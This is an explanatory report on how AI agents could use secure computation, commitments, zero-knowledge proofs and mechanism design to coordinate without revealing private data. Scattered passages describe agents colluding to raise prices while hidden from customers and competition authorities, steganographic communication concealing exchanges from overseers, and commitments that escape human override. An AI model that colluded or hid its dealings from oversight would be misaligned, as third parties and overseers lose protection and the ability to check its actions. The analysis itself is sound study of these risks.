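# Coordinating AI agents without exposing their private information

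## The problem and the tools

An AI agent is a program that does work such as booking, buying or negotiating for a person or organisation, called its principal. Most agents today are large language models with access to other software. When agents of different principals deal with one another, they often need to combine information that only one side knows, such as a price limit, a medical record or a plan. Cryptographers, chip designers and economists have developed tools that let a group compute a joint result from such private information, or check one another's promises, while revealing little else. Much of this work is decades older than language models. A recent proposal is to let agents choose and run these tools themselves, in seconds, for dealings too small or too quick to justify lawyers and auditors. People disagree about whether this would mostly aid cooperation or mostly help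 agents and firms hide things from those who should be checking on them.

### Three hauliers and one order

Suppose three haulage firms, A, B and C, have agents that book loads for them. A customer wants to move 20 tonnes on a given day. A has room for 9 tonnes, B for 7 and C for 6. Together they could take the load with 2 tonnes to spare, but no firm knows the others' figures and none may reveal its own. Their agents only need to know whether the three figures add up to at least 20.

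Exchanging the figures openly would answer the question, but it could harm C. A haulier with idle lorries will often accept a low rate rather than have no work, so a rival that learns C's figure can offer C poor terms for its share of the job, or undercut it on the next one. C may also owe its customers confidentiality, and a sudden jump in spare capacity suggests that a large client has left. Nothing obliges C's agent to give the true number, either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes information as a strategic asset that any selfish actor has reason to protect, and adds that conflicting interests can block sharing even where everyone would gain from it. Its example is the sale of a used car. The seller of a good car would gladly reveal its condition, but the buyer cannot rely on the seller's word, so the car may go unsold. Disclosure is also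 hard to undo, because people and organisations cannot reliably forget what a rival has told them.

If the agents keep silent, the firms lose the order. Silence can also prevent a deal between just two parties. Suppose a customer would pay up to £1,000 for a delivery that costs the haulier £900. The haulier, not knowing the customer's limit, asks for £1,100 in the hope of a better margin; the customer, not knowing the haulier's costs, offers £800. Both gambles are reasonable, but the two sides miss a deal worth £100 to them together. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can guarantee a trade every time one would benefit both sides, if both are free to walk away, nobody subsidises the deal and neither knows whether the other's valuation leaves room for one. Hammond and colleagues trace some damaging conflicts to the same kind of uncertainty. Parties that are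 unsure of each other's strength or aims may end up in fights that both could have avoided. They argue that more capable AI may not remove these failures by default, because the failures come from incentives and not from a lack of skill.

### The trusted mediator

If all three firms completely trust a fourth party, it can act as a mediator. Each agent gives the mediator its figure in confidence. The mediator adds up the figures and announces only "yes", so the order goes ahead without any haulier learning another's figure.

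Cryptographers judge protocols against this imaginary trusted mediator. Roughly, they call a protocol secure if a cheating participant can learn or cause nothing beyond what they could with the mediator in place. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), applies this ideal to AI agents. It sketches an agent in which one component specifies what a trusted third party should do and another designs a cryptographic protocol to replace that party.

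Real mediators include auditors, certification bodies and online platforms. In *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (2026), the Cambridge computer scientist Martin Kleppmann points out that they are slow and expensive, giving the example of a buyer who has to fly someone out to inspect a factory. ARIA worries more about the power mediators can gain. If every transaction between two agents runs through a shared platform, the platform sets the rules and fees and can see everything.

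Even a perfect mediator has limits, and any tool that only imitates one has the same limits. The answer itself reveals information, which is called output leakage. If the mediator announced the total, 22 tonnes, A could subtract its own 9 and learn that B and C have 13 between them. With only two firms, A would learn its rival's exact figure. A bare "yes" tells A only that B and C have at least 11. Keeping the computation secret does not reduce this leakage. A mediator also cannot know whether C's 6 tonnes exist. Finally, Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies to mediated bargains too, so perfect confidentiality alone cannot ensure that every worthwhile deal happens.

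The three firms could also use the same sum to keep prices high. Idle lorries push prices down, so if the firms learn their total spare capacity, they can work out how many lorries each should keep in the yard so that supply falls just short of demand. None of them has to trust the others with its own figures. This is collusion, meaning coordination among agents that serves them and harms third parties, or that defeats the purpose of the system they work in. The firms do the same addition in both cases but act differently on the result, and the customer who pays the higher price sees none of this.

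### What each tool does

Secure computation replaces the mediator with a protocol. The three agents exchange messages that look like random numbers to their recipients. At the end, each agent learns only the agreed output, here the single word "yes", and what it implies about the inputs.

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. C's agent sends a message that fixes "6 tonnes" without showing it, and can open the message later so the others can check that the figure has not changed. C therefore has to choose its number before hearing the others.

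A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. B could prove that the figure in its envelope matches a fleet record that an insurer has digitally signed, while keeping the record private.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is sealed hardware that runs a program so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter it. The hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The hauliers can use this to check, before they send any data, that the program adds three numbers and outputs one word. They then depend on the chip's manufacturer instead of a mediator. ARIA considers secure hardware practical already, though with weaker guarantees than cryptography, which it considers not yet practical for many applications. For now, it suggests hardware for low-stakes dealings, and cryptography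 for high-stakes ones where the computation is light or the parties can accept the overhead.

None of this gives C a reason to tell the truth. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, starts from the outcome the designer wants and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. If the hauliers split the fee in proportion to declared capacity, each of them gains by exaggerating. A stiff penalty for each tonne of promised capacity they fail to provide can make exaggerating unprofitable. Language-model agents might write such rules themselves. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a short ARIA-funded project on whether agents that distrust one another can design, negotiate and follow them.

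### Commitment and privacy, each in two senses

Opening C's envelope proves that C wrote down 6 tonnes on Monday, but it does not ensure that C's lorries appear on Thursday. For that the firms need a binding commitment, an arrangement that verifiably ties an agent to a future course of action. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as something that is either impossible or costly to go back on, and call it credible when others believe that the agent will follow through. C could commit by paying a deposit that it forfeits if the lorries do not arrive, or by giving control of its booking system to a program in a TEE that C cannot switch off. In ARIA's examples, an agent might verifiably erase part of its memory, change its own goal or give up some of the actions open to it. Binding commitments are easily confused with cryptographic ones, and ARIA itself writes of "cryptographic commitments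 to specific actions", although strictly a cryptographic commitment fixes a value and does not constrain what an agent does.

Similarly, hiding information from other agents and hiding it from an overseer are separate design decisions. An overseer is the human, institution or monitoring system responsible for checking what agents do. For the hauliers, it might be a competition authority. The firms could run a secure computation that hides A's figure from B and still give the authority a way to open the records, or at least a proof of which question they asked, but they could also give it neither.

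Some researchers want the cryptography mainly to help the overseer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. The devices would record cryptographic commitments to all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any commitment, and that data would go to a verification facility designed to preserve privacy. ARIA's thesis, on the other hand, lists steganographic communication, which conceals the true nature of an exchange from oversight, among the abilities that set agents apart from humans and ordinary software.

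### What the proponents expect, and what worries them

ARIA hopes for new kinds of contract, in a sense broad enough to include security protocols. A small clinic could arrange to share selected health data in seconds, where today it would need bespoke legal agreements and specialist cryptographers. A delivery van's agent could pay residents' agents a few pence for driving down their street. A borrower could show a lender a financial history and know that the lender had deleted it afterwards. These examples reflect a political preference for many agents, each holding its own principal's information, over one system that holds everybody's.

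ARIA also believes that work on coordination can progress separately from work on alignment, the effort to make agents faithful to their principals' wishes, even if the agents are misaligned. That is convenient for research, but tools that work regardless of agents' goals will also work for misaligned agents. The thesis lists as an open safety question whether agents that have learned cryptography might "collude and cartelise against humans" if they are misaligned or in the wrong hands. Its planned safeguards are mostly organisational, including an oversight board, a responsible release process and a ban on uses that could induce surveillance.

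The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a collaboration between the University of Cambridge and several partners with a £2.4m grant from ARIA, has a narrower aim. *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, on the website CCTI opened in November 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which a manufacturer's agent is looking for a component and hears from a supplier it has never dealt with. The supplier's agent claims that the supplier meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially sound, but the records behind these claims are confidential. CCTI hypothesises that cryptographic proofs will let agents that have never dealt with each other reach agreements that humans, or AI without cryptography, would not.

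Kleppmann, who co-leads the centre, acknowledges that cryptography only proves relations between numbers, so he proposes starting from facts that somebody can already vouch for. A steelmaker that claims to use a low-carbon process could use authentic bank transactions and the matching invoices to prove that it bought no coke but a great deal of green hydrogen and renewable electricity. It would also have to prove that it was not reselling someone else's dirty steel. Kleppmann calls the result compelling evidence, which seems right, but it depends on the bank's digital certificate, on sensors that nobody has tampered with and on the bodies that issue certificates. CCTI speaks of doing without trusted intermediaries, but the steel example still needs them to sign individual facts, though no longer to judge the whole claim. B's proof about its fleet would likewise be only as reliable as the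 insurer's record. The centre plans to use language-model prototypes to measure how far proofs help distrustful agents to agree.

Hammond and colleagues are more guarded about credible commitments, which they call "dual-use" in a report issued by the Cooperative AI Foundation, though the foundation does not necessarily endorse its views. An AI system that can commit to erasing what it learns is easier to trust. But ransomware also works better when the attacker can commit to restoring the victim's files on payment, and being able to commit to retaliation makes threats more credible. Some commitments may also convince others only to the extent that no human can intervene. The report's extreme example is Perimeter, the Soviet system for guaranteeing a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated, which left little chance to override it once triggered. In the haulier example, a device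 that holds C to its delivery promise could also hold C to a promise to keep its lorries in the yard.

### Kinds of evidence, and a test to come

The evidence on these tools comes in several kinds. A theorem can establish what a protocol reveals for every possible input, but only under its assumptions, such as that a certain mathematical problem is hard or that most participants follow the rules. Economic models work out what rational parties would do if they could prove facts or make binding commitments, given payoffs chosen by the modeller. Measuring cost, speed and leakage in working code requires prototypes, which tend to be much smaller than the systems they represent. Experiments with language-model agents can show whether the agents keep secrets, accept valid proofs or collude, but a different model or prompt may give a different result. Auctions and other systems in use have been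 tested with real money and real adversaries, but people or simpler software usually made the decisions, so the lessons apply to AI agents only by analogy.

ARIA is preparing a test, the Arena, that would bring several of these together. ARIA's programme page, *Scaling Trust*, describes it as a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, operating machines and selling real products, while red teams earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the first funded teams, including CCTI. These teams are building tools to compete in the Arena. One challenge under consideration would award agents points for finding what their private data have in common and deduct points if any agent learned more than that. The launch has slipped from October 2026 to early 2027.

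ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (March 2026) suggested two main scores for each agent: how well it completes its task and how well it follows its security policy. Neither would measure harm to a third party. Three haulage agents that kept one another's figures secret and quietly raised the price to the customer could do well on both. The designers of the challenges and a planned safety committee would have to catch them. The committee is to give independent opinions on matters such as challenges that might produce harmful capabilities.

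## What cryptographic proofs guarantee

A security proof is a theorem about a protocol, and it guarantees only the properties included in its definition of security.

### Comparing a protocol with a mediator

A list of requirements, such as that the inputs stay secret and the result is correct, is not a reliable definition of security, because nobody can be sure the list is complete. Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen (2009) show this with a sealed-bid auction in *Multiparty Computation, an Introduction*. Suppose a bidder can turn a rival's encrypted bid into an encrypted bid one euro higher without being able to read it. The bidder learns nothing and the goods correctly go to the highest bid, so both requirements hold, yet no honest bidder would want to take part. A further requirement could rule out this trick, but it might not rule out others.

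Cryptographers avoid such lists by comparing the protocol with the trusted mediator in the haulage example. The auction above fails this comparison because a rival can alter an encrypted bid, which the rival couldn't do if bidders gave their bids privately to a mediator.

To prove that a protocol is secure, a cryptographer writes a program called a simulator. The simulator receives only the dishonest agents' own inputs and the agreed output, which is all those agents would have had with a trusted mediator. It must then produce a fake record of every message they would have received in the real protocol. If nobody can tell the fake record from the real one, the agents learned nothing from the real messages that they could not have worked out from their inputs and the output. Lindell (2017) notes in *How To Simulate It* that the same idea underlies the standard definitions for encryption and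 zero-knowledge proofs. Security is perfect if the fake and real records have exactly the same probabilities, statistical if the probabilities differ by a negligible amount, and computational if they differ by more but no feasible program could tell the records apart.

### Adding three capacities in secret

If hauliers A, B and C have 4, 7 and 11 tonnes to spare, their agents can find the total without a mediator by additive secret sharing. They add modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. Any modulus larger than the highest possible total would work. A's agent splits its 4 into three shares. It picks 30 and 50 at random, then sets the third share to 25 so that the three add up to 105, which leaves a remainder of 4. It keeps the 30 and sends the 50 to B and the 25 to C over private channels. The other two agents do the same with their own figures.

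| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's capacity | 30 | 50 | 25 | 4 |
| Shares of B's capacity | 60 | 20 | 28 | 7 |
| Shares of C's capacity | 5 | 90 | 17 | 11 |
| Column sum | 95 | 59 | 70 | 22 |

Each agent adds up its own column and announces the result. The three column sums come to 224, which leaves 22, the true total.

A has now seen a 60 from B, a 5 from C and the announced sums 59 and 70, but it cannot work out B's capacity from these. If B had 8 tonnes and C had 10, B's shares could have been 60, 20 and 29, and C's could have been 5, 90 and 16. A would have seen the same numbers. Every other way of dividing 18 tonnes between B and C fits what A saw equally well.

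The simulator for A is given only A's input of 4 and the total of 22. It picks the two incoming shares and B's column sum at random, then sets C's column sum so that the three column sums add up to 22. Its output has exactly the same probability distribution as the real messages, so the protocol is perfectly secure against an agent that follows the rules but studies everything it receives.

### From sums to any function

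The hauliers only need to know whether they have room for 20 tonnes, but this protocol reveals the exact total. To hide the total, the agents must stop before the announcements, while each still holds one share of it, and run a further protocol that compares the total with 20 tonnes.

Addition alone cannot do this. Suppose the total is below 32 and write it in binary, with digits worth 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. It is at least 20 exactly when the first digit is 1 and at least one of the next two is 1. If p, q and r stand for these three digits, the answer is p × (q + r − q × r), which comes to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The number 22 is 10110 in binary, so p = 1, q = 0 and r = 1, and the formula gives 1. Agents that hold shares of the digits and can multiply shared numbers can compute this and open only the final 1. (They also need multiplication to get the digits in the first place, for instance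 by sharing each capacity digit by digit and adding with carries.)

Multiplying is harder than adding because each agent's share of one number must be multiplied by the other agents' shares of the other number. Donald Beaver found a way around this in 1991. The agents prepare, in advance, shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c, none of which any agent knows. To multiply x by y, they open the differences d = x − a and e = y − b. These reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random. The product of x and y is c + d × b + e × a + d × e. Since d and e are now public, each agent can work out its share of this expression from the shares it already has.

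Addition and multiplication are enough for the agents to compute any function that a computer can. Cramer and colleagues explain that a program with a fixed input size can be rewritten as a circuit of AND and NOT operations. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, NOT b is 1 − b, and b AND c is b × c.

Andrew Yao introduced secure computation in 1982 with the puzzle of two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without revealing anything else. According to *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018), he presented his general solution for two parties only in talks over the next few years. One party encrypts every operation in a circuit that represents the computation, and the other works through the circuit without learning what the encrypted values stand for. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson extended the result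 to any number of parties in 1987. A year later, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Wigderson, and separately David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård, showed that if enough of the parties are honest and they have private channels, security doesn't depend on assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

### Agents that break the rules

So far all the agents have followed the protocol. Suppose instead that C's agent waits until it has received 95 and 59. Its own column sum is 70, so it can calculate that the total is 22, but it announces 67. The others calculate a total of 19 and give up on the order, and only C knows that the load would have fitted.

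Cryptographic commitments prevent this. A common method uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any message into a short fingerprint. Nobody should be able to recover the message from its fingerprint, or to find two messages with the same fingerprint. To commit to a number, an agent joins it to a long random string and publishes the fingerprint of the result. To open the commitment, the agent reveals the number and the string, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint. Without the random string, A could hash all 101 possible column sums and see which one matched.

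If all three agents commit to their column sums before anyone opens a commitment, C can still commit to 67, but it must do so without seeing the other agents' sums. The effect is the same as telling a mediator "8 tonnes" instead of 11, which C could always have done.

However, C can also wait for the others to open their commitments and then refuse to open its own. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) analyses a game in which a player seals a choice in an envelope and may later destroy the envelope instead of opening it. A player who destroys the envelope loses. A cryptographic commitment can replace the envelope, but somebody has to impose the penalty for not opening it.

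No protocol can remove this problem in general. In 1986 Richard Cleve studied two parties that toss a coin by exchanging messages. Neither knows the result at the start and both know it at the end, so at some point one must know more about it than the other. If that party dislikes the likely result, it can stop at that point and bias the other's result. Cleve proved that in a protocol of r rounds, one party can always shift the odds by an amount on the order of 1/r. More rounds can reduce the bias but never remove it. The result extends to larger groups in which half or more of the members may cheat, because one can treat each half as a single party.

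Cryptographers later found some functions that two parties can compute fairly, but most protocols against a dishonest majority provide only what Evans and colleagues call security with abort. The cheaters see the output first and then decide whether the honest parties get it. This may be tolerable for the hauliers, because an agent that quits reveals itself as the cheater. It is worse when the output itself is valuable, as when two firms search their combined data for the location of a fault.

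### How many may cheat

Cramer and colleagues collect the limits for protocols that must be able to compute any function. In the table below, "curious" agents follow the protocol but pool everything they see, and "malicious" agents may deviate from it in any way.

| Dishonest agents are | What security depends on | How many can be dishonest | Of 3 | Of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Private channels only | Fewer than half | 1 | 4 |
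| Curious | A hard mathematical problem | All but one | 2 | 9 |
| Malicious | Private channels only, no chance of error | Fewer than a third | 0 | 3 |
| Malicious | Private channels and a reliable broadcast, tiny chance of error | Fewer than half | 1 | 4 |
| Malicious | A hard mathematical problem | Fewer than half | 1 | 4 |
| Malicious, and may stop others getting the result | A hard mathematical problem | All but one | 2 | 9 |

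Three hauliers would need a fourth agent to withstand one malicious member without using a broadcast channel or assuming that some computational problem is hard, because malicious members must make up less than a third of the group.

An honest majority helps because its members can finish the computation without the others. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme makes this possible, whereas additive sharing loses the secret if any share is lost. Cramer and colleagues illustrate Shamir's scheme with five parties and arithmetic modulo 11. To share the number 7, the dealer picks a random curve that has the value 7 at zero, here 7 + 4X + X², and gives the parties its values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 1, 8, 6, 6 and 8. Three points determine a curve of this form, so any three parties can recover the secret. The last three compute 10 × 6 + 7 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by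 11. Two parties learn nothing about the secret, because a curve through their two points could have any value at zero.

These theorems take the number of dishonest agents as given. Cramer and colleagues suggest thinking of the adversary as a hacker who breaks into the participants' computers. If seven of ten AI agents run on the same language model, an attack that works on one may well work on all seven. Having ten separate principals would then offer much less protection than the table suggests.

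Larger groups also have to communicate more. In the addition protocol, every agent sends a share to every other, so n agents send n × (n − 1) shares: 6 for three agents, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred. The classic protocols for general functions repeat a similar exchange for every multiplication, although in later designs communication grows more nearly in proportion to n. A large group can instead give its shares to a few servers. A thousand hauliers using three servers send only 3,000 shares, but everyone's confidentiality then depends on the servers not pooling their shares. The time these protocols take in practice has to be measured on prototypes.

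### Proving a statement without revealing why it is true

Commitments stop an agent from changing a number after committing to it, but the number may already be invalid. In an exercise by Cramer and colleagues, an agent is entitled to learn one of two secret bits, x or y, and picks which by entering 0 or 1. The protocol computes (1 − s) × x + s × y, where s is the agent's entry. An agent that enters 2 gets 2y − x, which is different for each of the four possible pairs of bits, so it learns both. To prevent this kind of cheating, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had every party prove, along with each message, that it had computed the message correctly from inputs it had committed to. The proof must be zero-knowledge so that it doesn't reveal those inputs.

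Claus Schnorr's protocol, from 1989, is one of the simplest cryptographic proofs. A small example uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat after eleven different values because 2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1. An agent has a secret number, 7, and publishes 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128. The published number works like a public identity, and the protocol lets the agent prove that it knows the secret behind it.

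The agent picks a random number, 4, to use only once, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 3. The agent computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and reduces it modulo 11, because exponents repeat every eleven steps, so its answer is 3. The verifier checks that, modulo 23, 2 raised to the answer equals 16 times 13 raised to the challenge. The left side is 2³ = 8. On the right, 13³ reduces to 12, and 16 × 12 = 192 reduces to 8, so the proof is valid.

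An impostor could prepare for one challenge but not for two. Suppose an agent that has sent 16 can answer the challenge 3 with 3 and the challenge 5 with 6. The answers differ by 3 and the challenges by 2, so doubling the secret must give 3 modulo 11, which means the secret is 7. Anyone able to answer two challenges therefore knows the secret or can work it out. In this toy version an impostor succeeds one time in eleven, and with numbers of realistic size almost never. By the same arithmetic, an honest agent that uses its random number twice reveals its secret.

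The verifier learns nothing about the secret, 7, because a simulator can again produce a valid record without it. The simulator chooses the challenge 3 and the answer 9 first, then works backwards to the opening message that fits, 12. The record "12, 3, 9" passes the check because 2⁹ and 12 × 12 both leave a remainder of 6. Records made this way look exactly like real ones, as long as the verifier picks its challenges at random.

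Anyone can fake the record of an interactive zero-knowledge proof, so the record proves nothing to an auditor who sees it afterwards. The proof convinced the verifier only because the verifier chose the challenge after seeing the opening message. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed in 1986 how to remove the verifier's turn. The agent computes the challenge by hashing its opening message, so it cannot predict the challenge before fixing that message. Anyone can then check the proof at any time. Designers who want agents' dealings to be open to later inspection would choose this non-interactive version, while agents that want to convince each other without leaving evidence would choose the interactive one.

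Zero-knowledge proofs exist for any statement with evidence that a computer can check quickly, not just for knowledge of a secret exponent. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed this using map colouring. Suppose an agent knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. It shuffles the colours, commits to the colour of each country, and lets the verifier pick one border. It then opens the commitments for the two countries on either side. The verifier sees two different colours, but learns nothing about the original colouring because the colours were shuffled. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must fail. On a map with 100 borders, a cheating agent therefore escapes detection in each round with a probability of at most 99 per cent. Over 1,000 rounds, with fresh shuffles and commitments each time, that probability falls to at most about 1 in 23,000. Computer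 scientists can translate any quickly checkable statement into a question about whether a map can be coloured this way, so this protocol covers all such statements.

Modern systems translate the statement into equations instead, and some produce proofs far shorter than the evidence. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) uses such proofs to support claims about an AI model's performance and fairness while keeping its weights secret. Haulier B's proof that its capacity matches a record signed by its insurer would be of the same general type.

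### What the proofs leave out

The definition of security lets dishonest agents choose their inputs and, as Evans and colleagues point out, a corrupt party can run the protocol on any input in place of its "real" one. If C falsely enters 30 tonnes, the protocol will add up the figures correctly, but the order will fail on the day. A zero-knowledge proof helps only if someone reliable has signed the figure, as with B's fleet record. These definitions do not address whether a self-interested party such as C would want to lie.

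Agents can also talk outside the protocol. C's agent may mention C's idle lorries in a chat with A's agent an hour before the secure computation starts. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) observes that cryptographers' threat models do not cover agents conversing in free-form language. Language-model agents communicate mostly this way, so I would not assume that a proof about one protocol covers everything the agents reveal.

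The usual definition also doesn't stop an agent from revealing its own input on purpose. Evans and colleagues raise this problem for voting. A voter who can show the random numbers used to encrypt their vote can prove how they voted, which makes it possible to buy or coerce votes. Similarly, firms that have agreed to rig a sealed-bid auction could each prove to the others that they bid as promised, while the auction's secrecy would hide the collusion from everyone else. Cryptographers can design protocols that leave no such evidence, but they have to do so deliberately.

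Evans and colleagues warn that a protocol can be secure on its own but totally insecure when two copies run side by side, which is a risk for agents that run many protocols at once. An agent might copy a commitment that it received in one negotiation, present it as its own in another, and open it as soon as the original sender does. Ran Canetti's universal composability framework (2001) addresses this by requiring protocols to remain secure whatever else is running alongside them. Proofs in weaker frameworks may not hold in a marketplace where many protocols run at once. Even a sound protocol must also be applied carefully. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) describes errors that were common in papers using secure computation to analyse private data.

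The output also reveals some information about the agents' private figures. This does not count as a breach in the proof, because the simulator is given the output. From the total of 22, the agent holding 4 learns that the other two together hold 18. If A and B pool their figures, they learn that C holds 11.

Announcing only "at least 20" leaks less, but an agent can learn more by repeating the computation. Suppose A enters 2 instead of its true 4 and the result is "yes", so the others must have at least 18. It then enters 1 and the result is "no", so they have less than 19. After two runs, A knows that the others have exactly 18, which the comparison protocol was supposed to hide. Every message was correct, and the proof of security still holds for each run. Agents that can start a new computation in seconds will need limits on how often they may do so.

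### Adding noise to the output

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, is a partial remedy for output leakage. It adds random noise to the result so that no single participant's data has much effect on it. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one participant's entry multiplies the probability of any set of possible results by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, changing one haulier's figure can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 per cent. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

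The usual way to protect a total is to add noise with an average size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one participant can change the total. If a haulier can have up to 25 tonnes free and ε is 1, the noise averages 25 tonnes. For three hauliers with a total of 22 tonnes free, that noise is larger than the total itself, so the result is useless to them. For 3,000 hauliers with a total of around 22,000 tonnes, the same noise is only about 0.1% of the total. Differential privacy therefore suits statistics about large groups much better than deals among a few agents.

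Repeated questions weaken the guarantee because the values of ε add up. Participants must also generate the noise inside the secure computation, or whoever added it could subtract it. Differential privacy protects each participant's contribution but not the total, so if 3,000 firms wanted the total to restrict supply, a slightly noisy figure would work just as well.

### Hard problems and the findings of 2026

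The security of adding numbers by secret sharing doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve, provided the channels between the agents are private. On the internet, though, agents get private channels from encryption, and most encryption does depend on such problems, as do Schnorr's proof and the hash commitment. In the toy example, anyone can find the secret 7 by trying eleven exponents. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody is supposed to be able to find the secret in a reasonable time. Halpern and colleagues note that a player with unlimited computing power could read the commitments in their game. People believe real attackers can't do this mainly because decades of attempts have failed.

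AI models had some success in these attempts in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that a model had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and improved an attack on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. A more serious disclosure came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly stated that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and they have not published their methods or named the affected schemes.

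Both companies advise moving faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. The current standards from NIST, the US standards institute, do not have the newly found weaknesses. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the US National Security Agency had given the same advice three days earlier. Schnorr's proof in its usual form needs replacing in any case, because a large quantum computer could find the secret exponent.

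The replacements have been attacked too. Several NIST standards are built on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic released a new quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs far more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which are already hopelessly impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. The group still expects improvements, and it recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can replace any one scheme quickly. It was somewhat reassured that Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices.

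Goldwasser, one of the field's founders, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the foundations of cryptography are not crumbling and that such scrutiny makes the field stronger. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the public evidence so far supports her. The theorems are unaffected because they guarantee security only if certain problems are hard.

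The harm from a failed assumption depends on the tool and on how long the secret matters. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption fails. A haulier's spare capacity on a given day will no longer matter by then, but a patient's medical record may still be sensitive in forty years. However, an attacker who learns to forge a proof of identity next year cannot use it in a deal that closed this year. Agents that handle long-lived secrets therefore have the strongest reason to prefer secret sharing among an honest majority, with post-quantum encryption on the channels between them.

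## Replacing a trusted mediator: results from mechanism design

Security proofs usually divide participants into honest ones, which follow the protocol even when it is against their interests, and dishonest ones, which may do anything. An agent that bargains for a haulier fits neither description. In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, Halpern and Teague (2004) proposed assuming that participants follow a protocol if and only if doing so raises their expected utility, where utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much a participant wants them. Under this assumption, some secure protocols fail because nobody has a reason to take part properly, while others work better because participants who cheat have something to lose.

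### A traffic light as a mediator

Two drivers, A and B, reach a narrow crossing from different roads, and each can wait or go. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's. The payoffs come from *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000).

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A goes | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both drivers waiting is not an equilibrium, since either would do better by going. One going while the other waits is an equilibrium, but it favors the driver who goes. Each driver tossing a coin to decide is also an equilibrium, but they would crash a quarter of the time and get an average payoff of only 2.5 each.

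An ordinary traffic light gives green to one driver at random and red to the other. Each driver's average payoff is 3, and neither gains by disobeying. This is a correlated equilibrium, an idea from the economist Robert Aumann. A mediator picks a combination of moves at random and tells each player its own move, and no player gains by choosing a different one.

A light with private signals can do better. Suppose it shows "A goes", "B goes" or "both wait" with equal probability, and each driver sees only their own signal. The average payoff rises to 3⅓. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red, and gets 5 by going. A driver who sees red thinks the other is equally likely to have red or green, so waiting is worth (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and going is worth (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying. The signals must stay private, because a driver with red who could see that the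 other also had red would go.

A mechanism is a rule that turns what participants report or do into an outcome. Suppose a traffic light gave green to whichever of two drivers claimed to be in the greater hurry. Both would exaggerate. Instead, each driver could bid for the right to go first, with the higher bidder getting the green light and paying the lower bid. A driver who values going first at 60p then does best by bidding 60p. Bidding less risks losing a turn that was available for under 60p, and bidding more risks paying over 60p for it. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible if truthful reporting is in every participant's own interest.

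### Two players without a mediator

The drivers might try to replace the light by talking before they reach the crossing. Imre Bárány showed that two players with unlimited computing power cannot generally do this. By talking, the drivers can alternate between Nash equilibria and average 3 each, but they cannot reach 3⅓. Dodis and colleagues proved that if the players' computing power is limited and secure two-party computation is possible, they can use cryptography to achieve the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium by exchanging messages before they play.

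In the protocol, A encrypts the three pairs of signals and shuffles them. B picks a pair without being able to read it, re-encrypts A's half so that A cannot recognise it, and sends that half back. A decrypts it to learn its move. A then opens B's half of every pair, still in shuffled order, and B reads the half from the pair it picked. Zero-knowledge proofs stop A from rigging the list and B from returning something that was not on it.

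A learns its move first and could then quit. Cryptography alone cannot prevent this, by Cleve's theorem, but here the drivers still have to cross. If A quits, B goes, and A can do no better than wait and get 1. Following a red signal would have been worth 2.5 to A, and following a green one 5, so A is always worse off quitting.

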